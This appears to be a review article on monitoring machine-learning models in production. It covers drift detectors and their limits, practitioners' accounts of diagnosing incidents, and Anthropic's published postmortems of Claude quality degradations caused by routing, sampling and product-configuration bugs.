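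Singh writes in the summary that this correction substantially reduced false alarms, but in the detailed results the counts are identical with and without it at every batch size from 50 to 500. The uncorrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov counts are also suspiciously low for 14 tests a day, so the software may have applied a correction in both runs. The study used only one dataset and five repetitions of each setting, so its PSI figures are useful as a warning, but its comparison of corrections is unreliable.

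A detector with a low false alarm rate can still be a poor choice, because it may miss real changes. Singh also gradually raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years. During the largest change, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of days, and its first alarm came after two days on average. MMD, which the Ontario team used on X-ray embeddings, never detected the change. Singh attributes this to its kernel's default settings.

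### Changes that did little harm

In very large batches, trivial changes can again be statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers go from 50% men to 50.5% men. With 100,000 customers, the PSI is only 0.0001, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, which is strong evidence of a change that few people would act on.

Even a large change in the data can leave a model's accuracy intact. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested 15 label-free drift and confidence signals on 14 changes in real data. They called a change harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven of the 14 were harmful by that definition. They used batches of 128 records and set the alarms to go off on about 5% of unchanged batches.

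Their version of MMD detected most of the harmful changes, raising an alarm on between 68% and 100% of batches. But it also raised an alarm on every batch for five of the seven changes they classed as harmless. In one of those five, accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. Some of the other alarms are easier to defend, because the harmless group included accuracy drops of up to 4.5 points, which an operator might well want to know about.

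An invented example shows why drift and harm can differ so much. A lender's model is wrong about 5% of salaried applicants, 5% of retired applicants and 30% of self-employed applicants. At first, all the applicants are salaried. If retired applicants replace half of them, the data changes a lot but the error rate stays at 5%. If self-employed applicants replace a tenth of them instead, the data changes much less but the error rate rises to 7.5%. The effect on accuracy depends on whether the new applicants belong to groups the model often gets wrong, and a drift statistic gives those groups no special weight. The 2026 paper proves a general version of this and concludes that no monitor that uses only features can track harm perfectly.

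Changes in the inputs can still lower a model's accuracy, even when the right answer for each input stays the same. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) simulated changes of this kind, and accuracy fell significantly for almost every combination of model and dataset. A model may do badly on inputs that were rare in its training data.

### More correct alarms and worse models

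Some systems retrain automatically after each alarm, so a mistaken or unnecessary alarm can do harm. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (Vaquet and Hinder, 2026) studies this in stream learning, where a model predicts the label of each new example and then learns from the true label.

The experiments used four generators of artificial data, with 500 streams from each. Every stream had 1,000 examples and one sudden change near the middle, after which the correct answer for some inputs was different. Each of three kinds of model was tested with each of three drift detectors, which gave 36 combinations of generator, model and detector. All the models kept learning throughout, but an alarm reset the model so that it started again from scratch.

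The benefit of a reset depended on how severe the change was. In the "Sine" streams the labels flipped, so almost everything the model had learned was wrong, and a reset clearly helped. In the "SEA" streams the change was mild, and models that got a correct alarm made more errors than models that got none and kept learning.

Vaquet and Hinder then checked how the number and timing of alarms related to the model's error rate:

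| What they compared with the error rate | Combinations tested | More went with more errors | More went with fewer errors | No clear relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of false alarms | 36 | 26 | 2 | 8 |
| Distance of the first alarm from the change | 36 | 23 | 3 | 10 |
| Number of correct alarms | 29 | 12 | 2 | 15 |

The results for false and late alarms are as expected, but the result for correct alarms is more surprising. Vaquet and Hinder attribute it to the repeated resets. Each stream changed only once, so a second correct alarm added no new information, but it still reset the model, with at most about 550 examples left to learn from.

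The rule for counting correct alarms probably made the effect look stronger. For this comparison, an alarm was correct if it came within 200 examples of the change, before or after. An alarm 150 examples before the change therefore counted as correct, even though it couldn't have been a response to the change. When only later alarms were counted, fewer combinations showed a significant relationship. Some of the correlation may also exist because errors cause alarms. Detectors such as ADWIN, one of the three, track the model's mistakes, so a model that makes more mistakes may trigger more alarms.

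The experiment is therefore better evidence against automatic resets than against accurate detection. An operator can ignore a second alarm about the same change, or keep a model when its old knowledge is still useful. Vaquet and Hinder give the example of a change that makes the labels noisier but leaves the best decision rule the same. The model's error rate rises, but retraining it from scratch would only discard good data.

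### A thousand loans with the same features

In a hypothetical example, a bank's model gives each of 1,000 loan applicants a 10% risk of default, and the bank lends to all of them. In effect, the model predicts that everyone will repay. If 100 people default, that prediction is right for 90% of the applicants, and the model's risk estimates are perfectly calibrated.

The next year, 1,000 new applicants have exactly the same features as the old ones, but interest rates have risen and 250 of them default:

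| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| PSI on every feature, compared with the first year | 0 | 0 |
| Distance between embeddings, compared with the first year | 0 | 0 |
| Average confidence that the applicant will repay | 90% | 90% |
| Applicants who default | 100 | 250 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 75% |

The attribution maps would also be the same, because all these signals are calculated from the inputs and the model, and neither has changed. A larger batch or a better encoder would therefore make no difference. Solozobov's label-free monitors missed a change of this kind in card transactions.

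Du Pisanie and colleagues explain that banks usually count a customer as having defaulted after three missed payments in a 12-month cycle, so they don't have all the labels they need to check a year's predictions until the year is over. Meanwhile, they monitor the applicants' features. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that the data behind a debt-collection model can look stable while inflation or higher interest rates make people less able to pay.

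### What a bank would have to assume

The loan example is one case of a general limit. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that an operator can't work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data without an assumption about how the data changed. The assumption has to be strong enough to determine how likely each label is for each new input. This is true even if the operator knows everything about the old data, including the labels, and everything about the new inputs.

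They discuss two common assumptions that meet this requirement:

- Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but each input has the same chance of each label as before. The new inputs must also be of kinds that appeared in the old data.
- Under label shift, the assumption behind the earlier pneumonia example, the mix of labels changes, but the inputs that go with each label look the same as before.

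The two can give different results for the same data. Suppose 200 of a bank's 1,000 past applicants had a missed payment on their record. Of those 200, 120 defaulted, as did 80 of the other 800. The model predicts default for anyone with a missed payment, so it was right about 120 defaulters and 720 people who repaid, an accuracy of 84%. Now 400 of 1,000 new applicants have a missed payment, and the bank has no labels for any of the 1,000.

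| | Old applicants | New applicants under covariate shift | New applicants under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a missed payment | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Share who default | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Model's accuracy | 84% | 78% | 72% |

Under covariate shift, 60% of applicants with a missed payment still default and 10% of the others do, which gives 300 defaults. Under label shift, 60% of defaulters still have a missed payment and 10% of people who repay do, so 600 people must default for the share with a missed payment to reach 40%. Both explanations fit the new applications perfectly, so the bank has to choose using knowledge from outside the data. If the missed payments came from people who had moved from another lender, covariate shift might be reasonable. A recession that pushed more people into default would be closer to label shift.

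Covariate shift would be the wrong assumption for the 1,000 applicants, because their chance of default rose from 10% to 25% while their features did not change. Assuming label shift would help only if defaulters had different features from other applicants. More defaults would then have changed the mix of features, but that mix stayed the same.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence, which needs labels only for the old data. If the model was right on 84% of the old data, the operator finds the confidence level that 84% of old examples exceed. The estimated accuracy on the new data is the share of new examples above that level. On a range of image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. But if the features and confidence scores stay the same, the estimate does too, so the bank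 would get the same estimate in both years.

### Monitoring the model's disagreement with itself

One response to these problems is to measure how drift affects the model instead of how it changes the data. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced D3M, which makes many slightly different versions of a model's last layer. These versions should mostly agree with the original model on familiar data. D3M raises an alarm if the largest disagreement on a new batch is unusually high.

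The team tested D3M on hospital records with a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. When they trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on later years, its accuracy barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and ran it on data that included other age groups, its accuracy fell clearly, and D3M detected the change. All the methods they compared with D3M also detected this change, so D3M's advantage was that it raised few alarms when the change was harmless.

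D3M's results on small batches were unreliable. On heart disease data from other hospitals, it detected the harmful change in an average of 69% of batches of 50 patients, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. The paper also proves that D3M can tell harmful changes from harmless ones, but only under assumptions about how the data and the right answers change. The result by Garg and colleagues implies that assumptions of this kind are necessary.

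The 2026 comparison of 15 signals introduced a related method called CALD, which briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while still getting a set of older, labelled examples right. If the new batch resembles the older examples, the two goals conflict and the model does worse on the labelled set. If the batch is unfamiliar, the model can do both, so CALD raises an alarm when the error on the labelled set is unusually low.

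With a model called TabICL, CALD raised an alarm on at least 99% of batches for six of the seven harmful changes and on 71% for the other. It raised no alarm on at least 87% of batches for three of the harmless changes, but raised one on every batch for two others. These results may be slightly optimistic because the team chose one setting using data they knew had changed, which an operator would not have in advance. However, a fixed setting gave similar detection on average.

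CALD and D3M can both use the model to judge which input changes matter, but neither can help when the inputs stay the same and the right answers change. In the loan example, the applicants would produce the same level of disagreement in both years. The CALD paper lists this kind of change as outside the method's scope.

### Finding the people for whom accuracy fell

Labels remove this limit and can also help explain a drop in accuracy. TRIPODD, a method described in *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), measures how much each feature reduces the model's error in old and new labelled data. It raises an alarm if a feature's contribution has changed, and identifies that feature.

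Panda and colleagues compared TRIPODD with two detectors that look only at inputs. On all five real datasets in the comparison, the input-only detectors raised an alarm at every new window of data. In an artificial dataset where the rule for the right answer changed, TRIPODD identified the features involved and the other two found none of them. In a second dataset of this kind, one of the input-only detectors did just as well. An operator with enough labels to run TRIPODD could also count errors directly, so its main benefit is the list of features.

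An average can hide a serious problem for some people. SHIFT, from Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, looks for subgroups and works in two stages:

1. It tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount in any subgroup above a minimum size. It does this separately for changes in the inputs and for changes in how the inputs relate to the right answers.
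2. If it finds such a subgroup, it tests which features could explain the drop.

In a simulation where the right answers changed for one subgroup, SHIFT detected the change 56% of the time, using 8,000 labelled records from before the change and 8,000 from after it. MMD detected it 6% of the time. When the inputs changed instead, SHIFT detected the change 94% of the time and MMD 46%.

The team also tested SHIFT on a model that predicted whether people had public health insurance. They trained the model on census data from Nebraska and ran it in Louisiana, where accuracy was 13.7 points lower. SHIFT found a subgroup making up about half of the Louisiana data, on which accuracy had fallen by 19.4 points, and pointed to demographic features. Updating the model only for that subgroup and those features gave an AUROC of 0.748 on the Louisiana data, compared with 0.730 for retraining on everything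 and 0.692 for the original model. The margins of error for the two updates overlap, so the advantage of the narrower one is uncertain.

In a second case, a model that predicted patients' unexpected returns to hospital lost 6.1 points of accuracy when the team moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with low incomes or no insurance. Accuracy was 15.4 points lower in one subgroup, which made up about 42% of the new hospital's patients. The number of emergency department visits was the feature that best explained the drop for both kinds of change.

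The team suspected that the feature meant something different at the second hospital, and found that the two hospitals had extracted the visit counts from their records in different ways. Once they corrected this, SHIFT no longer found a significant drop due to changed inputs. A drift test on the visit counts might also have raised an alarm, but it would not have shown how much the mismatch reduced accuracy or which patients it affected.

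SHIFT's list of features is a starting point for such a check and does not prove a cause. SHIFT lists a feature when its test fails to rule that feature out as an explanation, so with little data it may list features that had nothing to do with the problem. It also needs outcomes from the new setting, which the team had for about 6,500 patients at the second hospital. The bank in the loan example could not run SHIFT on its new applicants until enough of them had defaulted or repaid.

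## What seven monitoring teams need to know to read their signals

SHIFT's developers could explain the drop in accuracy only once they knew how each hospital extracted its visit counts. Leest and colleagues asked people who run models for a living what knowledge of this kind they need and where they get it.

The researchers held seven focus groups at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. The 37 participants were 17 data scientists, 15 machine-learning engineers, three platform engineers and two people from the business side. Sessions lasted 54 to 82 minutes and used a printed poster that divided an AI system into six parts, from outside influences on the data to the application that acts on the predictions. Each group first placed its own system on the poster. Participants then explained how real incidents surfaced, how they investigated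 them and what caused them, while the researchers recorded the details on sticky notes. The researchers asked open questions and avoided suggesting particular kinds of information.

The accounts of incidents therefore rely on participants' memories. Leest and colleagues did not watch anyone investigate a fault, and they did not compare the accounts with dashboards, alert settings or incident tickets. Participants may well have remembered dramatic searches better than alerts that someone closed in a minute.

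### What the teams track

Leest and colleagues compiled a catalogue of everything the teams said they record systematically. These are some of the main entries:

| What teams record | Example | Teams, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics on predictions | Share of positive predictions | 6 |
| Statistics on inputs as they reach the model | Share of missing values in each feature | 5 |
| Actions taken after a prediction | How often the company intervenes | 4 |
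| Outcomes | Share of visitors who buy something | 4 |
| Running of the model | Response time | 3 |
| Statistics on raw source data | Number of rows | 2 |
| Graph of how data tables depend on each other | Source table to feature table | 2 |
| Rules about valid inputs | Age must be from 18 to 100 | 2 |

The catalogue has no entries for attribution maps, embedding statistics or calibration. Drift statistics are common but mostly simple, such as a feature's minimum, maximum or number of missing values. Confidence scores appear less directly. Three teams apply a threshold to the model's score to decide on an action, and teams also watch how the scores as a whole change over time.

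Some people at these companies may still look at attributions, since the researchers did not ask about each signal by name. Seven teams are also a small sample, and the data in their examples is mostly named columns, such as age or device type, which a team can check directly without computing an embedding. Teams that run X-ray classifiers might give a different list.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion, however. Several monitoring tools offer embedding comparison and attribution, but Naveed and colleagues found that their 94 sources gave these methods less attention than thresholds and measures of distribution change. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes an analysis of 85 open-source projects that use software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. The projects' developers rarely logged evidence about explanations, so an operator investigating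 last month's failure would have to compute the attributions again.

Demand for attribution in monitoring is higher than these figures suggest. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports on 36 interviews with people from Siemens, startups, technical associations and research institutes. Some data scientists already used saliency maps and Grad-CAM to trace errors during development. Interviewees also wanted explanations for running systems, to show which features mattered and help find the cause of an error. But they said that the methods take a lot of computing power and that too few people can interpret the results.

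### Four kinds of knowledge

The incidents show that operators need to know about the world the data describes, the pipeline that delivers the data, the rules that act on predictions, and the statistic itself.

The financial technology team reported that its model was retrained during a temporary event that had changed the incoming data. The model learned a pattern that then disappeared, and its performance fell. A drift alarm during the event would have been correct, but retraining was the wrong response because the change was temporary. Knowing that the change would not last takes information about the event, which recent data alone can't provide.

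Teams usually get this information from business analysts, who know about marketing campaigns and supply problems. Four teams also track their statistics separately for groups such as countries or types of customer. A national holiday might change sales in only one country, whereas a broken input can affect every group. The financial technology team used this reasoning when its model's output probabilities shifted. Every group had changed, though some had more false positives and others more false negatives. This suggested an internal fault, and the cause turned out to be an outage in an upstream system. The reasoning can fail, since a recession could also affect every group.

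Operators need to know the data pipeline because the table a model reads may depend on many others. At the smaller of the two online retailers, a table failed to refresh, and a second table built from it was missing part of its data. An operator who knew only the second table would not know where to look for the cause. Six of the seven teams reported data integrity problems, the most common type of failure in the study.

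The decision rules applied to a model's output can be wrong even when the model works correctly. At the financial technology company, people outside the machine-learning team configure many of these rules. A participant explained that a mistaken configuration can be technically valid, so the system behaves normally but takes the wrong action. Confidence, attribution and input drift can't reveal this mistake, because none of them depends on the rule.

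Two other teams mentioned thresholds that nobody had updated after the model improved. Suppose a company intervenes whenever a customer's risk score is above 0.8. A new model ranks customers more accurately but gives the riskiest ones a score of 0.7, so the interventions stop. To diagnose this, an operator has to know that the threshold exists and who owns it. A participant at one bank estimated that the bank has about a hundred rules for every model.

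An operator also needs to know what can change a statistic. The larger online retailer had an alarm on throughput, the number of predictions its model makes in a given time. When the alarm went off, a participant traced it to a feature that had arrived empty because an upstream system had stopped sending it. An operator who didn't know that missing data could trigger the alarm would have checked the servers first, because a sharp drop in throughput normally suggests that they are overloaded or broken.

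People who understand a statistic equally well can still disagree about whether it shows a failure. Data scientists in the study tended to call a model correct if its predictions matched the real frequency of an event, while business staff cared more about how many actions it triggered. Suppose 10% of 1,000 customers are likely to leave and the model flags 100 customers. A data scientist would consider that number correct, but a manager whose staff can call only 50 customers would consider it too high.

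### Two weeks, a few months and one dependency graph

Participants gave some indication of speed in three incidents:

| Team | Fault | What participants said about time | Has a dependency graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | Changed configuration where source data enters the system | Two busy weeks to find the cause | No |
| Smaller online retailer | Filter that removed a quarter of the data | A few months before anyone noticed | Yes |
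| Second bank | Filter that reduced the number of samples | Cause was "obvious from the graph" | Yes |

A dependency graph shows which tables and processing steps feed into which others. Suppose a model that usually receives 100,000 records a day suddenly gets 75,000. An operator with a graph can follow the data back from the model and check the count at each step. If 100,000 records enter a filter for inactive customers and 75,000 leave it, that filter is the step to inspect. Without the graph, the operator first has to work out which steps exist, often by asking the people who built them. The second bank's team used its graph in much the same way. When the number of samples fell, the team checked the filters one by one and found the one that caused the drop.

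The software that runs the processing steps can draw such a graph automatically, because it needs their order to run them. Only two of the seven teams described having one. Leest and colleagues write that the graphs dramatically reduce diagnosis time, but this is the participants' impression, not a measurement. The second bank did not say how long its diagnosis took, and its fault may have been easier to find than the financial technology company's, which lay several stages upstream. A graph drawn by one team's software may also leave out systems that belong to other teams.

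The smaller retailer's team has a dependency graph, but the filter went unnoticed for months. Participants did not say whether the team already had the graph then. A graph helps trace a problem that someone has already noticed. If the filter was running when the team collected its reference data, a drift statistic would not have revealed it either, because the same quarter of the data would have been missing from both the reference data and the later data.

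The two-week search happened at the financial technology team, which had experience with monitoring and was the only one of the seven that Leest and colleagues rated as advanced. The team kept a record of configuration versions, but a participant said that nobody automatically compares those versions with changes in the data, so the team might not notice that a sharp shift began just after a new configuration took effect. Showing configuration changes on the same timeline as the drift statistics would be an easy improvement, though a shift that follows a configuration change isn't necessarily caused by it.

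### Combining signals to reduce false alarms

The financial technology team also had trouble with false alarms, which it reduced by acting only when several signals changed together. One participant said, "if you combine a couple of signals, you get a much cleaner signal". For example, the team might treat a rise in missing values as important only if the predictions also shifted.

Combining two signals works partly because independent signals rarely give false alarms on the same day. It also helps the operator work out what happened. If missing values rise and predictions shift, the missing values may have caused the shift. With only one of these signals, the operator wouldn't know whether the missing values mattered or where the shift came from.

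The team did not report how many false alarms this removed or how many real faults it missed. A rule that alerts only when both signals move will miss any fault that moves only one. If a feature goes missing for a small group of customers, their predictions could be badly wrong while the overall distribution barely changes. The rule can also raise a false alarm, for instance when a successful sales campaign changes both the customers and the predictions. Whoever writes the rule also has to know beforehand which signals belong together.

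False alarms make people stop responding to alerts, which is known as alert fatigue. Naveed (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners, who reported that alert thresholds were hard to set and that monitoring added to their workload and caused alert fatigue. An engineer quoted in *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) described the difficulty of being on call as "alert fatigue and the domain expertise necessary to know when to take action". That paper gives the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave. Drift detection picked up every event, but the events differed greatly in how much they harmed the model and in the response they needed.

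*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers of public health data who received thousands of alerts a day, gave up on them, and went back to inspecting the data by hand. When the alerts they checked were uninteresting, they couldn't tell whether the day was calm or the thresholds were badly set. Adjusting the thresholds to suit the reviewers often meant that the system caught only the kinds of anomaly they already knew about. A team that builds combined alarms from its past incidents could have the same problem.

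### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Most of the teams depend on someone noticing that an output looks wrong. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," said a participant from the smaller retailer. Participants in five of the seven sessions described such informal checks, which were sometimes angry phone calls. Only two teams had turned knowledge of their field into automatic rules, such as a valid range for a customer's age or an expected share of positive predictions.

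Simple range checks are easy to write, but they catch only impossible or very unusual values. An analyst might also know that a particular customer should never get a particular offer, or that a combination of individually normal values is suspicious. Two teams wanted to turn judgements like these into tests. Someone would have to get this knowledge from the experts and choose which cases to test, because nobody can list them all.

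Knowledge about outside events is even harder to record because it keeps changing. Teams told Leest and colleagues that they had no way to log these events as they happened, so they had to talk to an analyst each time an alert puzzled them. Knowledge of the system is also spread across teams. Data engineers usually check the tables, machine-learning teams watch the predictions, and analysts watch the decisions. A team that wants to map the whole system needs the others' cooperation, and one team had more urgent gaps to fill first.

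*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) suggests recording this knowledge by drawing the routes by which a change in the environment or in the system's own parts can reach the model's data. According to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, software can then divide responsibility for a shift among the possible causes, using the same game-theory rule as SHAP. This applies attribution to the whole system instead of to one prediction, and it could help an operator decide between undoing a pipeline change and retraining the model. But the software can only assign responsibility to causes that people have already put on the map.

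In production, none of the 37 participants used causal graphs, written playbooks for outside events or models of possible scenarios. Leest and colleagues conclude that researchers emphasize recording the outside environment much more than companies do.

In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 30 of the 94 sources reported gaps in skills or organisation, such as unclear responsibility for a monitor, but only ten described an approach that addressed them. Nine sources reported problems with measuring drift and telling it apart from normal variation, while 18 addressed them. Tool makers seem to have put more effort into the statistics than into the knowledge needed to read them. Another literature review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, agrees with the focus groups about alert fatigue and differing ideas of correctness, but it cites Leest and colleagues for alert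 fatigue, so it doesn't independently confirm that finding.

### Can domain experts or engineers do this alone?

Decker and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about who should monitor AI systems. Some named service technicians, machine operators and automation engineers, who would need training and well-designed dashboards. Others thought the range of tasks required deep knowledge of AI, so the work would fall to data scientists and AI engineers. A third view was that the job is too broad for one person and needs a team, though skilled people are scarce.

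They also disagreed about what to watch. Some favoured the model and others the data. For some uses, the advice was to watch only a business measure, such as a factory's output, and examine the AI if that measure fell. A business measure is easy for non-experts to understand, but it may be slow to show a fault and can change for many other reasons. The smaller online retailer in the focus groups wanted to detect faults with its technical measures before they showed up in its business measures. A participant there said it was hard to trace a change in business results back to a change in the model.

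The incidents support the team view, at least for companies like these. An engineer could find the empty feature without knowing much about shoppers, but might need an analyst to recognise a temporary event. An analyst might see at once that an action was wrong without knowing which table or threshold caused it. Training one person to do both jobs could be slow, because Decker and colleagues found that data scientists without access to domain experts can take months to learn what they need to know.

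People also disagree about how much of this work software could do. The practitioners in the 2025 survey wanted tools that create monitors automatically and recommend fixes. The four academic researchers Zohra and Johnson interviewed were more sceptical. One wanted a tool to suggest remedies during training, such as a lower learning rate. Another said software could check the shape of the data, but deeper problems would still need a person. Four interviews are too few to settle the question, and the two groups may have been thinking of different tasks.

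Most of these studies asked the people who build or maintain models. Decker and colleagues interviewed only one domain expert, and the focus groups had two business participants out of 37. *A Human-Centric Take on Model Monitoring* (2022) also chose engineers who deploy and maintain models, partly because the researchers expected they could explain the needs of particular businesses. Much of the evidence about what domain experts contribute therefore comes from their colleagues. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would give the same alarms to engineers, domain experts and mixed pairs, and measure how often and how quickly each group found the cause.

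## Drops in quality at Claude and Codex that users noticed first

The smaller online retailer in the focus groups relied on colleagues to spot bad outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI build the models they run and have far more money for monitoring, but in 2025 and 2026 both learned from customers about problems with Claude and Codex. Both then published detailed accounts of what they found.

### Three faults at Anthropic in August 2025

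Users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company couldn't at first tell these complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three faults in the systems that run its models.

One fault sent some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers being prepared for prompts of up to a million tokens. From August 5, it affected about 0.8% of requests to the model. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests to them, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic does not explain why short requests got worse answers on these servers.

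Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first message, so one user could get poor answers for a whole conversation while another had no trouble. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, affecting at most 0.18% of requests on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.

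A second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, AI chips designed by Google. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. When Anthropic announced the problem with Opus, Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* called it notable because users' complaints about declining model quality often turn out to be unfounded.

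### How the most probable token disappeared

The third fault was in the step that chooses a token after the model has computed the probabilities. Claude uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%, and draws one at random. Finding the most probable tokens is slow when the probabilities are spread over tens of chips, so Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which was supposed to make mistakes only about the least likely tokens.

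Suppose a model has written "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 95%, "located" 4% and "Lyon" 1%. (The numbers are invented.) If the shortcut loses "Paris", the software chooses between the other two. After rescaling, "located" has an 80% chance and "Lyon" 20%, so a wrong answer that should appear once in 100 attempts appears once in five.

The fault developed in four steps:

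1. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when they were set to choose it every time. Engineers added a workaround.
2. They later traced this to rounding. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to more precise 32-bit numbers for speed. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore disagree.
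3. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to remove this mismatch. They also removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in approximate top-k. For certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

A simplified example shows how rounding can lose a token. The 16-bit format has no number between 0.5 and about 0.504, so it stores 0.501 as 0.5. If one operation calculates the highest probability as 0.501 and the next accepts only tokens with at least that probability, the second operation rejects the most likely token because its stored probability is 0.5.

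Engineers struggled to reproduce the top-k fault because it depended on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on September 4. It rolled back the change on Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported problems consistent with the fault. It never reproduced the problem on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too. Anthropic then switched to an exact search after finding that it no longer slowed the model down much.

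### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Anthropic normally tests a change with benchmarks and spot checks, and releases it to a small group first. It says this was not enough for several reasons. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one wrong token may not change the final answer that a benchmark grades. Privacy rules also limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore often knew that people were unhappy but lacked the conversations they needed to reproduce the problem.

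The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, because it was a standard operation. Tests on a correctly configured server can't reveal that some users' requests are going to a different one. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

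### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code users complained again the following March. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the company's own products. This time, Anthropic found nothing wrong with the servers running the model.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits. A message in the program told users about the change, and most kept the new default. But many complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7. A monitor could have measured the drop in quality, but whether the shorter waits were worth it depended on what users wanted.

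On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to save money. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. The change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of that record, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' allowances faster, because the altered conversations no longer matched the stored copies that lower the cost of repeated requests.

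The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10. When they later gave the faulty code to two models for review, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

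On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

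| Fault | Start | Fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Corrupted output | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Most probable token dropped, Haiku 3.5 | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 | 9 or 10 |
| Most probable token dropped, Opus 3 | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 12 | 17 or 18 |
| Lower default effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
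| Reasoning cleared on every turn | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Length instruction | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

These are roughly mitigation times, though some faults lasted longer for some users. The routing fix, for example, did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud until September 16. Anthropic's dates can also differ by a day. The postmortem gives two start dates for the dropped-token fault, and an earlier status notice, quoted in Willison (2025), dates it from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic does not say when it first noticed each fault, so we can't divide these times into detection and diagnosis. The shortest time is for a change that Anthropic made while its engineers were already investigating complaints.

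### What users could see for themselves

In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The article doesn't describe the method in enough detail to judge that figure. According to Nolan, Anthropic executives at first attributed the problems to changes made to reduce delays and token use, and many users suspected that the company was saving computing power. Anthropic denies ever degrading its models on purpose.

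Another customer analysed saved Claude Code transcripts and concluded that the model was thinking much less than before. bcherny, who works on Claude Code, replied that a recent update hid the reasoning from the display without reducing it. The update also left the reasoning out of locally saved transcripts, which probably affected the analysis. But the customer may have been partly right, because bcherny also confirmed two changes that could reduce how much the model thought: the lower default effort, and letting the model determine how long to think.

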